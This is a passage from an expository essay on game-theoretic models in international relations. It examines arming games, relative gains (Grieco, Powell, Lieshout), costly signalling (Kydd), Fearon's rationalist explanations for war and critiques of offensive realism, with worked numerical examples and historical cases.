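Two governments that are arming against each other could be in any of the first three rows, so counting arms races won't show how common the Prisoner's Dilemma is. The right policy differs by row. States in a Prisoner's Dilemma need a treaty with penalties, states in a Stag Hunt may need only a way to watch each other comply, and in Deadlock no arms treaty is worth negotiating. Telling the games apart requires evidence of how each government valued joint restraint, the outcome that did not happen. Even the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, written by officials whose job was to work out what Britain wanted, omitted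 that outcome.

### Preferences over outcomes and over actions

Modellers have a good partial answer to Jervis. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, distinguishes a state's preferences over outcomes (how it ranks final results) from its preferences over actions (which steps it would rather take). In a game, the modeller takes the ranking of outcomes as given and uses it to explain which actions the state chooses.

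In the Stag Hunt, a state can change its behaviour without changing its preferences. Suppose a state arms because it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at only 40 per cent. Inspectors then report from the rival's shipyards, and the state raises its estimate to 70 per cent, which is enough for it to restrain itself. It still ranks the four outcomes as it did before. Some of what looks like a change in preferences is therefore a change in beliefs or circumstances, which a game can explain.

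This answer fails for the original arming game. Powell points out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a player's best action doesn't depend on what the other side does, so anyone who knows how the player ranks the outcomes already knows what it will do, and the distinction disappears. He suspects that Jervis and Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, treated the two kinds of preference as one partly because both concentrated on this game. The point also counts against realists who use the game. If they explain A's arming by saying that A prefers arming alone to joint restraint, and joint arming to restraining alone, the game has added very little to the assumptions.

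Powell adds that the distinction "should not be pushed too hard", because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. Governments want to be armed alone only for what the weapons will get them or prevent. So the entries in the arming table are estimates of how some later game would go, and an analyst can try to model that game instead of guessing.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in every period how much to arm and whether to attack. Weapons help a state to deter attack or take territory, and they also influence how the two sides settle a set of disputed issues. A state can therefore have a reason to out-arm its rival even if it doesn't value superiority for its own sake, because it expects better terms on, say, fishing rights or a border. The states can agree to limit their arms, but only up to a point. When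 a state pays for deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and attack relatively more attractive, so the other side has to spend more to deter it. This feedback can occur even when each state knows whether the other wants its territory.

Models of this kind overcome much of Jervis's objection, because they replace an assumption about arming with an explanation. They still need an assumption about how much each state cares about the disputed issues, and Jervis denied that realism could supply one. He accepted that each superpower wanted to limit the other's influence and would therefore try to stop any faction the other backed, but he argued that nobody could deduce from this which countries or factions either superpower wanted to win. To find that out, an analyst has to look inside the state, at its ministries, parties and interest groups.

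Oye's contributors also considered where payoffs come from. They treated deeper causes as affecting cooperation through payoffs, and several studied those causes, including ideology before the First World War and economic conditions in trade wars. Oye cites John Ruggie's argument that the spread of liberal economic ideas led governments to value mutual openness more, and Timothy McKeown's finding that recessions make trade protection more appealing. Governments can also change payoffs on purpose. A state that buys defensive weapons gains less from a surprise attack and frightens its rival less. A state that stations troops on an ally's exposed frontier would suffer if it abandoned that ally, so its promise to stay is easier to believe.

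This helps to explain preferences that differ from one game to the next, but preferences that change during play are harder to accommodate. The repeated arming game, in which mutual restraint can survive, assumes that the payoffs stay the same from year to year, and Oye calls a condition of this kind "quite restrictive". Jervis points to work on how new technology altered American attitudes toward anti-satellite weapons, and to a theory in psychology that people often form their preferences by observing their own behaviour. If the theory applies to governments, a state that begins arming out of fear may come to value its forces for their own sake. Its Stag Hunt would then have become Deadlock, and inspections that might have worked at the start would no longer help.

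### Changing one aim

Suppose A is a security seeker, a state that wants only to be safe and to spend as little as possible on safety. Arming while B restrains then keeps A safe but wastes money, so A ranks it below joint restraint and the arming game becomes a Stag Hunt. It now makes sense for A to restrain if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same, whereas in the original game A did better by arming however likely B was to restrain. The only change from that game is that A gets nothing from superiority, since anarchy, geography and the weapons are the same.

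Most real states presumably fall between these two. Let *s* be the value A places on superiority itself, so that arming alone is worth 3 + *s*. The expected payoff from restraining is still 1 + 3*p*, while the expected payoff from arming is now (3 + *s*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + (1 + *s*)*p*.

If *s* is below 1, restraint is at least as good as arming when *p* is at least 1/(2 − *s*). A must think B is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint if *s* is 0.5, and at least five-sixths likely if *s* is 0.8. If *s* is above 1, A is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and does better by arming however much it trusts B. A mild taste for superiority can therefore have the same effect as deep distrust, and an observer who sees A arm while B is probably peaceful can't tell whether A wants superiority or distrusts B.

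### Grieco's relative gains

Realists have made the same objection to liberal models, whose payoffs look neutral but also depend on a theory of what states want. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) criticized the neoliberal institutionalists, who accepted that states live in anarchy but used games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that institutions can help them cooperate. Grieco thought they had overlooked how much states care about relative gains, or what a state gains compared with what its rival gains. He quoted one of them, Arthur Stein, admitting that counting only a state's own returns was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest".

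Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". By this he meant that a state's basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. It will turn down a deal that brings it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and criticises the formula in which Grieco expressed this:

U = V − *k*(W − V)

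V is the state's own payoff and W is its rival's. The coefficient *k* measures how much the state minds the gap between the two payoffs, and U is the outcome's value to the state once that gap is taken into account. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies.

Applied to the Stag Hunt, the formula leaves joint restraint at 4 and joint arming at 2, because both sides get the same payoff in each. Arming alone gives A 3 and B 1, so it is worth 3 + 2*k* to A. Restraining alone is worth 1 − 2*k*. The condition for restraint then simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2 + *k*.

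| *k* | Arming alone | Joint restraint | Joint arming | Restraining alone | Chance of B's restraint that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 75 per cent |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | No chance is high enough |

When *k* is above one half, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. An analyst who accepts Grieco's view can therefore assume that states get nothing directly from superiority and still arrive at the original arming game, provided that states care enough about the gap in payoffs.

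Repetition still helps, though less than before. If both states apply the formula to the original arming game, arming alone is worth 4 + 3*k*. With *k* at 1, mutual restraint can last only if each state values next year's payoff at least four-fifths as much as this year's, up from one half. Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder here, but rules it out only where cooperating benefits one side more than the other.

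Lieshout gives an example of this kind, in which a deal would bring one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. Under his formula, with *k* at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7(35) = 0.5, so the state accepts. If the partner gained 26 units instead, the state would refuse only if *k* exceeded 25. Lieshout concludes that the formula can make cooperation easier, which is the opposite of what Grieco intended. Cooperation is easier only compared with the verbal rule, since a state that ignored the gap would value the first deal at 25 rather than 0.5. But Lieshout has found a real inconsistency, because under the rule the state refuses whenever its partner gains more, while under the formula it can accept if its own gain is large enough to make up for the gap.

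He also objects that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy should join an alliance even if its ally will gain far more. The analyst should compare U with the state's payoff from refusing, which may be well below zero.

The formula also fits poorly with the word "defensive". In Lieshout's quotation, Grieco says that gaps in a state's favour add to its utility while, "more importantly", gaps in its partner's favour reduce it, yet the formula uses the same *k* for both. Suppose instead that A minds falling behind but gets no pleasure from being ahead. Restraining alone is still worth 1 − 2*k*, but arming alone goes back to 3, so joint restraint remains A's favourite outcome however large *k* becomes. To restrain, A now needs *p* to be at least (1 + 2*k*)/(2 + 2*k*), which is three-quarters when *k* is 1 and seven-eighths when *k* is 3. A purely defensive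 state may need a lot of reassurance, but it is never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula restores the arming game only because it rewards a state for being ahead, which a state that only wanted to keep its position would have no reason to care about.

### Is rivalry a desire or a circumstance?

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, gave realists a different way to defend relative gains. Scholars had traced the dispute between realists and neoliberals to different assumptions about what states prefer. Powell built a model in which the preferences stay the same and the constraints change. If a rival could use its larger gain to attack later, even a state that cares only about its own welfare has good reason to worry about relative gains. If an attack would lose the rival more than it gained, the state has no such reason, and cooperation becomes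 feasible.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) restates Powell's case for students and compares it with the way economists study firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both maximise profit, and they explain the firms' very different behaviour by their markets rather than by how much each wants profit. On this view, a theory should explain how much a state worries about relative gains, and realists who assume this concern have mistaken an effect for a cause.

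A simple calculation, much cruder than Powell's model, shows how a state's circumstances can be mistaken for its preferences. Suppose that A cares only about its own payoffs, now and later. Let *f* be the chance that force becomes usable between A and B, and let *c* be the amount A would then lose for each unit B had gained over A, or win for each unit A had gained over B. A deal today is worth V − *fc*(W − V) to A, which is Grieco's formula with *k* equal to *fc*. If *f* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, then *k* is 1 and Lieshout's deal is worth −10, so A refuses. If *f* falls to 0.1, then *k* is 0.2 and the deal is worth 18, so A signs even though its preferences haven't changed.

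Powell says that Grieco's formula may be read in this way, as a "reduced form", a shortcut that records the result of a process without showing how it came about. He doubts that Grieco read it so, because Grieco seemed to claim that every model of a state must include a term for relative gains. An analyst who treats *k* as a permanent desire will use the same value for a nuclear rivalry and a dispute over dairy tariffs, whereas one who treats it as a product of *f* and *c* has to ask in each case how B could use its gains against A. If the two countries no longer plan for war with each other, B may have no way to do so, and *k* should then be close to zero even if they are fierce commercial competitors.

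Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains. He may well be right. Jervis had mentioned goods that are competitive by nature, such as a place at the top of a hierarchy of prestige. A government that wants to lead the world in space flight will mind a rival's success even if it has no military use. But wanting prestige is different from fearing for survival, so a realist who relies on it has to give up the claim that anarchy alone makes states rivals.

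Duncan Snidal, the third participant, argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Lieshout's figures can illustrate why. If the two partners are the only states in the world, the one that gains 25 falls 35 behind the other. If there are also two bystanders that gain nothing, the other three states gain 20 on average, so the state that gains 25 moves 5 ahead of that average. If it stays out while others make deals, it falls behind. Grieco objected that Snidal, through his assumptions, avoided the realist argument. Averaging does leave out an important difference, because it gives a harmless bystander the same weight as a dangerous partner. In 1960, a deal that favoured the Soviet Union would have worried the United States even if it also put the United States further ahead of Switzerland.

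Wagner's more radical reply, which the blog post endorses, is that states fight over things they can divide, such as territory, where a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. All such gains are therefore relative, so there is nothing to debate. The post's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. China kept what it had, and India got less than it wanted. The argument is right about the line, but the agreement also affected the risk and cost of fighting over it, and both countries can gain from lowering those. The post treats such benefits as a dividend of the agreement, separate from the division, but a payoff has to include both.

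Powell's reply is the stronger of the two realist positions on relative gains because it answers the charge that realists just assume states are envious. But if concern for relative gains rises and falls with the threat of force, as Powell argues, anarchy can't explain it alone, because anarchy is constant. Anyone applying the argument still has to estimate how large the threat is.

### Survival at any price

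In a 2025 economic critique of offensive realism, Slenzok reports that Mearsheimer thinks protectionism is often justified if it costs the rival more than it costs the state that adopts it. Suppose a tariff costs A 1 and B 3. By Grieco's formula it is worth −1 + 2*k* to A, so A should impose it if *k* is above one half. If the tariff costs B only 1.1, *k* has to be above 10. A state that imposed every tariff that cost its rival more than itself would be putting an almost unlimited value on relative gains. Slenzok asks why it should, particularly if it is already fairly safe and needs the money for economic or ecological problems.

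Slenzok argues that offensive realism implicitly assumes survival is an absolute good, one that states never trade for anything else. Resources are scarce, so a government that buys a missile gives up whatever else the money could have bought. Each further unit of security is also worth less than the one before, because governments address the most pressing dangers first. He compares security with health, which people need for almost everything they do but still sometimes sacrifice for other things. A rational government might be content with the security of a regional power such as Turkey and spend its remaining resources on something else. Offensive realism has to assume that for most leaders the only level of security that counts is being a regional hegemon while no other region has one.

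Realists reply that states have to put survival first, because a conquered state can't pursue wealth, justice, the spread of its ideology or any other aim. This is a strong answer to one version of the objection about objectives, the complaint that realism ignores religion or prosperity. Realists can say that states with all sorts of aims share an interest in surviving, and that a theory can use this interest without listing their other aims.

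The reply doesn't meet Slenzok's version. Suppose a state values its situation at its chance of survival multiplied by the quality of what it enjoys if it survives. Survival is then a precondition in the strictest sense, since everything else is worth nothing without it, but the state will still trade some safety for other goods. If it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving and could raise it to 99, it should give up at most about 1 per cent of everything else to do so. If it could go from 50 per cent to 60, it should give up to a sixth. The reply therefore works for a state in serious danger but works badly for the United States, China and Russia, which Slenzok describes as exceptionally secure and which are the kind of state that Mearsheimer's theory is about.

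The assumption has a large effect on the matrix. If restraining alone is worth −*x* in the Stag Hunt, A restrains only if *p* is at least (2 + *x*)/(3 + *x*), which is 99 per cent when *x* is 97. Treating survival as absolute means letting *x* grow without limit, and then A arms unless it is certain that B will restrain. If, as Mearsheimer holds, states can never be certain of one another's intentions, A always arms. This conclusion depends on the size of *x*, and anarchy does not imply that *x* is infinite.

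Even an infinite *x* justifies arming only if arming is safer than restraint. Suppose B is 10 per cent likely to arm and, if armed, would conquer an unarmed A half the time. Restraint then carries a 5 per cent risk of destruction. If arming carried an 8 per cent risk of provoking a war that destroyed A, a state that cared only about survival would choose restraint.

Realists also disagree about how highly states value security. Grieco saw modern and classical realists as largely in agreement on anarchy and cooperation, but Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms*, argued that different assumptions about state behaviour split realism into two competing branches, one of them Waltz's. Slenzok cites Glenn Snyder's observation that Mearsheimer's great powers must value security much more than Waltz's do, and he accepts that his objection is weaker against realists who think a balance of power gives states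 enough security. Lieshout, who argues from realist premises throughout, includes diminishing utility among those premises and uses it to explain why states don't care only about acquiring the means of security. A realist can therefore accept Slenzok's economics, though an offensive realist probably can't.

Slenzok also questions what survives, since people can outlive both the territory and the autonomy in Mearsheimer's definition. Firms often benefit from a merger, and Slenzok suggests that North Koreans might benefit from annexation by the South. Mearsheimer and Rosato have replied that humans are social animals who build political institutions to protect their group, so that, unlike firms, "political entities exist in order to exist". Slenzok thinks this makes a supposedly hard-headed theory depend on devotion to an idea, since a soldier who dies for the nation has not put his own survival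 first. The theory does depend on such devotion, but this needn't trouble a realist much, because nationalism is common and a realist need only observe that states rarely agree to disappear. Some do, as East Germany did in 1990, so independence is a very strong preference that an analyst should check, not a law that follows from anarchy.

The payoffs must also include how much a state cares about the future. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers look far enough ahead to oppose a would-be hegemon on another continent decades before it could attack them. Slenzok doubts that leaders facing elections or rivals at home plan that far ahead. He also cites Shiping Tang's complaint that Mearsheimer gives states long time horizons when they prepare for conflict but very short ones when they consider cooperation.

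The repeated arming game shows how serious the inconsistency is. Mutual restraint fails in that game if states value next year's payoff at less than half of this year's. A state that impatient would value a payoff twenty years away at less than a millionth of the same payoff today, so it would spend practically nothing on a threat that distant. A realist can reply that patience does not help a state that a single betrayal would destroy. Oye's account supports this reply for surprise attack where the offence has the advantage, which he says is much like a game played once. But he classes changes in military budgets with repeated games, because a rival's overspending in one year leaves the next year's options much as they were. An analyst who explains today's spending in an ordinary arms race by a danger twenty years off therefore has to assume that states are patient enough for restraint to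 be possible.

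## Allowing for a rival whose aims are unknown

An analyst who sees B arm often can't tell whether B wants superiority or is simply afraid, and A's government has the same difficulty. Formal theorists' best answer to the complaint about objectives is to include this uncertainty in the model. The modeller lists the different things B might want, rather than choosing one in advance, and gives A a probability for each. Game theorists call each entry on the list a type. B knows its own type and A doesn't, but A can revise its probabilities as it watches what B does. Kydd, whose textbook leaves the content of states' preferences open, treats this sort of mistrust as a case of private information, which one side has and the other lacks.

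The model usually includes two types of state. A security seeker has the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, so it prefers joint restraint (4) to arming alone (3). A greedy state wants to expand even when it is safe. It has the payoffs of the original arming game, in which arming alone ranks above joint restraint, so in a single round it arms whatever its rival does.

The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that structural realists need greedy states more than they admit. He accused them of a "status-quo bias", because they assume that states want only to survive and then describe a world full of rivalry. If every state wanted only to survive, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear or any reason to join an arms race. Schweller concluded that greedy states cause conflict and that anarchy merely permits it. Structural realists can answer that states may have reason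 to arm even if no greedy state exists, as long as governments can't rule one out. The model can be used to calculate how much doubt it takes to make a peaceful state arm.

### How much doubt a peaceful state can afford

Let *q* be the probability that B is greedy. Suppose that A is a security seeker and expects B to restrain itself if B is one too. A's two options then have these values:

- Restraining is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*.
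- Arming is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*.

Restraint is at least as good as arming if *q* is at most one half. If B is a security seeker with the same doubts about A, the same holds for B, so restraint by security seekers is an equilibrium. When *q* is above one half, security seekers arm too. If *q* is 0.6 on both sides, 16 per cent of pairs consist of two security seekers, and both arm against a threat that doesn't exist. Even a low *q* doesn't guarantee peace, because arming by every type is an equilibrium at any value of *q*. A state that expects its rival to arm regardless should also arm.

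The threshold falls quickly as being caught unarmed gets worse for A. If that outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, A can accept at most a one-in-eight chance that B is greedy. As the loss grows without limit, any doubt about B justifies arming. Offensive realists advise states to act as though their rivals were hostile, however unlikely that is, so their advice depends on the assumption Slenzok attacked, that survival is an absolute goal.

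These thresholds match the earlier ones for the Stag Hunt, where A just guessed whether B would restrain itself. Here A bases that guess on a belief about B's aims, which it can test against evidence.

### Learning from what a rival does

Suppose A starts with *q* at 0.6 and then sees B admit foreign inspectors to its shipyards. A thinks nine in ten security seekers would do this, but only three in ten greedy states would. Of every 100 possible rivals, 60 are greedy, and 18 of those would admit inspectors. The other 40 are security seekers, and 36 of those would. By Bayes' rule, A should therefore lower *q* to 18/54, or one-third, which is low enough for restraint if A isn't badly exposed. If both types were equally likely to admit inspectors, *q* would stay at 0.6.

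If A's threshold is one-eighth, it needs more evidence. A second act of the same kind lowers *q* to one-seventh, and a third lowers it to one-nineteenth. But this calculation assumes that each act is an independent test, and a greedy state that had decided to pose as peaceful would probably pass all three.

A promise of peace is poor evidence, since a greedy state would make it too. A costly signal is an act that a greedy state would lose too much by copying. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list examples such as cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, or buying weapons that are mainly useful for defence. They also set out the best-known model of how such signals work, from Kydd's 2005 book on trust between states.

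Kydd's game has two rounds. In the first, each state chooses whether to restrain itself on a smaller issue, such as bombers near the border, and then sees what the other did. In the second, they face the main issue. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor *a*, so if *a* is 0.6, joint restraint on the bombers is worth 2.4 to a security seeker instead of 4. Security seekers restrain themselves on the main issue only if both sides showed restraint in the first round.

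Suppose each state sees a 25 per cent chance that its rival is a security seeker. If the main issue were the only one, every state would arm. If restraint in the first round convinces the other side, the total payoffs over both rounds are as follows.

| Size of the first issue (*a*) | Security seeker: restrain / arm first | Greedy state: restrain / arm first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.85 / 2.45 | 2.80 / 2.50 | A greedy state imitates a security seeker |
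| 0.6 | 3.55 / 3.35 | 3.40 / 3.50 | Only security seekers restrain themselves |
| 1.2 | 4.60 / 4.70 | 4.30 / 5.00 | Nobody takes the risk |

When the first issue is small, a greedy state gives up little by leaving the bombers at home and gains the chance to arm against a trusting rival later. When *a* is 0.6, the greedy state values the immediate advantage more than that chance. When *a* is 1.2, even a security seeker finds the first step too dangerous.

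More generally, let *t* be the chance that the rival is a security seeker. A greedy state imitates if *a* is below 2*t*. When *t* is below one half, a security seeker will go first if *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The second limit is always larger, so some first step always separates the two types. This is Kydd's main result, and it holds however little the states trust each other. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the greedy one gives up something it wants by showing restraint, so the security seeker is always more willing to take the risk.

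Offensive realists had denied this, arguing that if a step was safe enough for a frightened state to take, a greedy one could fake it at little loss. Kydd's proof answers the objection in principle, but the range of useful first steps can be very small. When *t* is 25 per cent, *a* must be between 0.5 and 1. The range is 0.2 to 0.25 when *t* is 10 per cent, and 0.02 to about 0.0204 when *t* is 1 per cent. Exposure narrows the range too. If restraining alone is worth −5, scaled down in the first round like everything else, the range at 25 per cent shrinks to about 0.09–0.1. No government can measure the importance of a bomber withdrawal that finely. A step below the range still carries some information, because greedy states imitate only some of the time, but it can't show for certain which kind of state took it.

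A state can do better by choosing a step that reassures its rival without making itself equally vulnerable. Swapping tanks for fixed fortifications greatly weakens a state bent on conquest but does little harm to one that seeks security. Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return, and would withdraw tank divisions from eastern Europe. A Soviet government that hoped to invade the West would have needed those divisions. The Soviet Union could give them up without risking conquest because it had nuclear weapons.

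Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random and gave each one the payoffs of a security seeker or a greedy state. Players learned the chance (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that their partner was a security seeker. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first round, the players guessed each other's type and earned a small payment for a correct guess.

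The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Security seekers made up fewer than 60 per cent of the players who restrained themselves in the first round when the stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

The players cooperated much less than the model predicts, though. The model implies that two security seekers should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When players started with a one-in-three chance of a peaceful partner, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may describe how people behave. That defence conflicts with Mearsheimer's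 claim that great powers are rational.

Students playing for a dollar face much lower stakes than cabinets deciding on war. Some of the students' caution may also have been sensible, because a player who suspects that other security seekers will be too afraid to cooperate has less reason to go first. Still, trust was hard to build even though the players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does.

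The model also treats each state's type as fixed, but governments change. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that new leaders will turn a security seeker into a greedy state before the main issue comes up. No signal from the present leaders can then bring *q* below 0.2. That is low enough for a state with a threshold of one-half, but not for one with a threshold of one-eighth. What Western governments learned about Gorbachev's aims was weak evidence about the aims of whoever would govern Russia thirty years later. Offensive realists have a stronger argument here than when they deny that signals can work at all.

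### When states have reasons to bluff

Even if fear of a greedy rival leads to an arms race, it doesn't by itself explain why states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are costly, so two states that could foresee a war's result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. Most realist accounts, including those that cite anarchy or the security dilemma, don't explain what prevents such an agreement.

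In Fearon's illustration, two sides are dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each side were certain it would win, fighting would look worth $80 to both, and no split could satisfy them. If rational leaders with the same information agree about the odds, a premise Kirshner rejects, such a disagreement means that at least one side is hiding something.

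War can occur even if the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose A knows that fighting would cost it $20 but isn't sure what it would cost B. If B's cost is also $20, B will accept $30. If B's cost is only $5, B will fight rather than accept less than $45. A can demand $55, which B will accept in either case, or $70, which B will accept only if its cost is $20. Let *r* be the chance that B's cost is $5. The larger demand is worth 70(1 − *r*) + 30*r* = 70 − 40*r* to A, which is more than $55 if *r* is below three-eighths. A rational A will therefore knowingly run a risk of war as high as 37 per cent.

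B could prevent this by revealing its costs, but A has no reason to believe it. If B's costs were high, it would still claim they were low, since it would get $45 instead of $30 if A believed the claim. Fearon argues that ignorance alone doesn't cause the war, because states could remedy it by talking if they had no incentive to misrepresent what they know.

He finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not put up with threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to conceal how strongly Berlin supported Austria, because knowledge of that support would make Germany look like the aggressor to British opinion and to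 its own Social Democrats. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do and pretended to support a British plan for a conference. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a sterner warning.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows that states sometimes hide their strength instead of exaggerating it. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved in the previous decade. According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have been too if it had known its real chances. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts about the quality of their troops, and Japan could not explain how it planned to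 win without spoiling the plan.

Costly signals offer less hope of peace here than in Kydd's game. A state that wants a rival to believe it will fight has to do something a bluffer wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, which can itself lead to war. Mobilisation may deter a greedy rival, but it may also convince a frightened one that it was right to be afraid.

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the distinction to American policy. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to build up military advantages and communicate resolve. If China or Russia is acting out of insecurity, Glaser argues, the choice is harder because the United States then faces a security dilemma. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he argues that a state's best policy depends on its motives, on material conditions such as power and the ease of attack, and on information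 about motives. In the arming game, motives determine the order of the payoffs, material conditions affect their size, and information determines *q*. That information includes what B believes about A, so before arming, A should consider how doing so would affect B's own *q*. Under Glaser's theory, cooperation is therefore the best policy in some conditions and competition in others, whereas under Mearsheimer's, competition is nearly always best.

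Particular wars remain hard to predict. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining one war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The $100 example supports his argument, because A makes the same demand of both kinds of B, and war follows only if B's costs are low, which A could not see. If an outside analyst could have learned B's costs from public evidence, A could have too, and it would have asked for less. An analyst can use a model of this kind to identify dangerous situations, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident about how a particular crisis will end.

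### Is the explanation still realist?

Realists can answer much of the complaint that they ignore what states want by treating motives as unknown. Legro and Moravcsik think that realists abandon realism when they give such answers. They use the term "minimal realism" for theories whose only core assumptions are anarchy and rationality, which liberals and institutionalists also accept. Liberal theories explain behaviour by differences in what states want, epistemic theories by shared beliefs, and institutionalist theories by institutions and the information they provide. Once realists allow all these explanations, they exclude only "intellectual scarecrows" such as plain irrationality or a world government.

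The charge fits the two-type game rather well. Whether B is greedy is a fact about preferences, *q* is a belief, and the inspectors who lower *q* probably work for an institution. Suppose A is exposed and has a threshold of one-eighth. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, A switches from restraint to arming, although neither side's military forces have changed.

Taliaferro, Wohlforth, Schweller and others debated the charge with Legro and Moravcsik. Realists can answer that Morgenthau distinguished states that want to preserve the existing distribution of power from states that want to overturn it, so differences in motive were part of realism long before anyone called them types. This is true and defends classical realism well, but it doesn't help a structural realist, because Waltz had promised to explain recurring outcomes without looking inside the state.

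A better answer for structural realists is that power determines how much a given doubt matters. If *q* stays at 0.2 and only A's exposure changes, an A that gets 1 if caught unarmed can restrain itself, while an A that gets −5 has to arm. Both governments have the same aims and the same opinion of B, but they act differently because of geography and military strength. Realists can add that anarchy makes the doubt so dangerous, since a state that trusts the wrong neighbour has nobody to rescue it.

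This answer works, but it reduces how much realism explains. Power determines where the threshold lies, but something else has to explain which side of it a state is on. If an analyst correctly forecasts that A will arm because B is greedy, the success is evidence for the analyst's reading of B but little evidence about realism. Legro and Moravcsik would have no objection if realists could show that motives follow from power, for example that states become greedy whenever they become strong. Some states have, but the constructivist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that five North Korean nuclear weapons would threaten the United States more than five hundred British ones. Any theory that measures only power would rank the British weapons as the greater threat.

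A modeller can also drop the realist label. Kydd's textbook describes realism and liberalism as having dwindled into strands of rational choice that emphasise different variables. Which strand a forecast belongs to may not matter to a modeller who just wants it to be good, but it does matter to a realist who wants it to count in favour of realism.

### The list of types and the first probabilities

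A security seeker can learn its rival's type only if the modeller included that type in the list of possibilities, so Kydd's result depends on which types are listed. Suppose we add an opportunist, which cares no more about the bombers than an ordinary greedy state but values arming alone on the main issue at 6 instead of 4. When *t* is 25 per cent, the opportunist imitates a security seeker whenever *a* is below 1. Security seekers refuse to go first when *a* is above 1, so no first step reliably separates the two types any more. In 1935 Hitler's government agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. A British analyst who considered only two types could have read this as a sign of modest aims, but Hitler's main ambitions were on land, so he gave up little by accepting a smaller fleet.

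The list can also be too harsh, since it might leave out a state that arms because its generals want the budget, or one that wants recognition as an equal and would stop once it had it. A two-type model forces an analyst to classify each of these states as greedy or frightened, and the advice for either type may be wrong for them. A longer list would help, but each new type needs its own payoffs and probability, and with enough types almost any behaviour by B becomes consistent with the model.

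The first probabilities, which statisticians call priors, also come from outside the model. In the Purdue experiment the computer announced them. Fearon's premise that rational leaders with the same information hold the same beliefs implies that they would also start from the same priors, but it doesn't specify what those priors should be. Bayes' rule determines how far A should revise its estimate when B admits inspectors, but not what that estimate should have been beforehand. A diplomat who has spent ten years in B's capital might put *q* at 0.6, while a minister who has never been there puts it at 0.9. After the inspectors go in, the diplomat's figure falls to one-third and the minister's to three-quarters. Both have applied the rule correctly, but the diplomat advises restraint and the minister still wants to arm.

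## Representing moral limits

Security seekers and greedy states want different things, but in the games so far, neither rules out any action on principle. Both arm whenever arming gives them a higher payoff. Anatol Rapoport, in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), and the political scientist Philip Green, in *Deadly Logic* (1966), attacked American nuclear strategists for leaving out moral limits.

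Rapoport was a prominent game theorist. Simpson, in a tribute to his peace research, credits him with Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, which won two computer tournaments. In a 1970 review of his books for The New York Review of Books, D. W. Harding highlighted Rapoport's view that a "rationality" which ignores what people feel about destroying other people is fatally flawed, and his suspicion that strategists were trying to make war seem a normal event among civilised nations again. Rapoport also thought the strategists had chosen the wrong game, because they treated the superpowers' rivalry as zero-sum and assumed that each player cares only about its own result.

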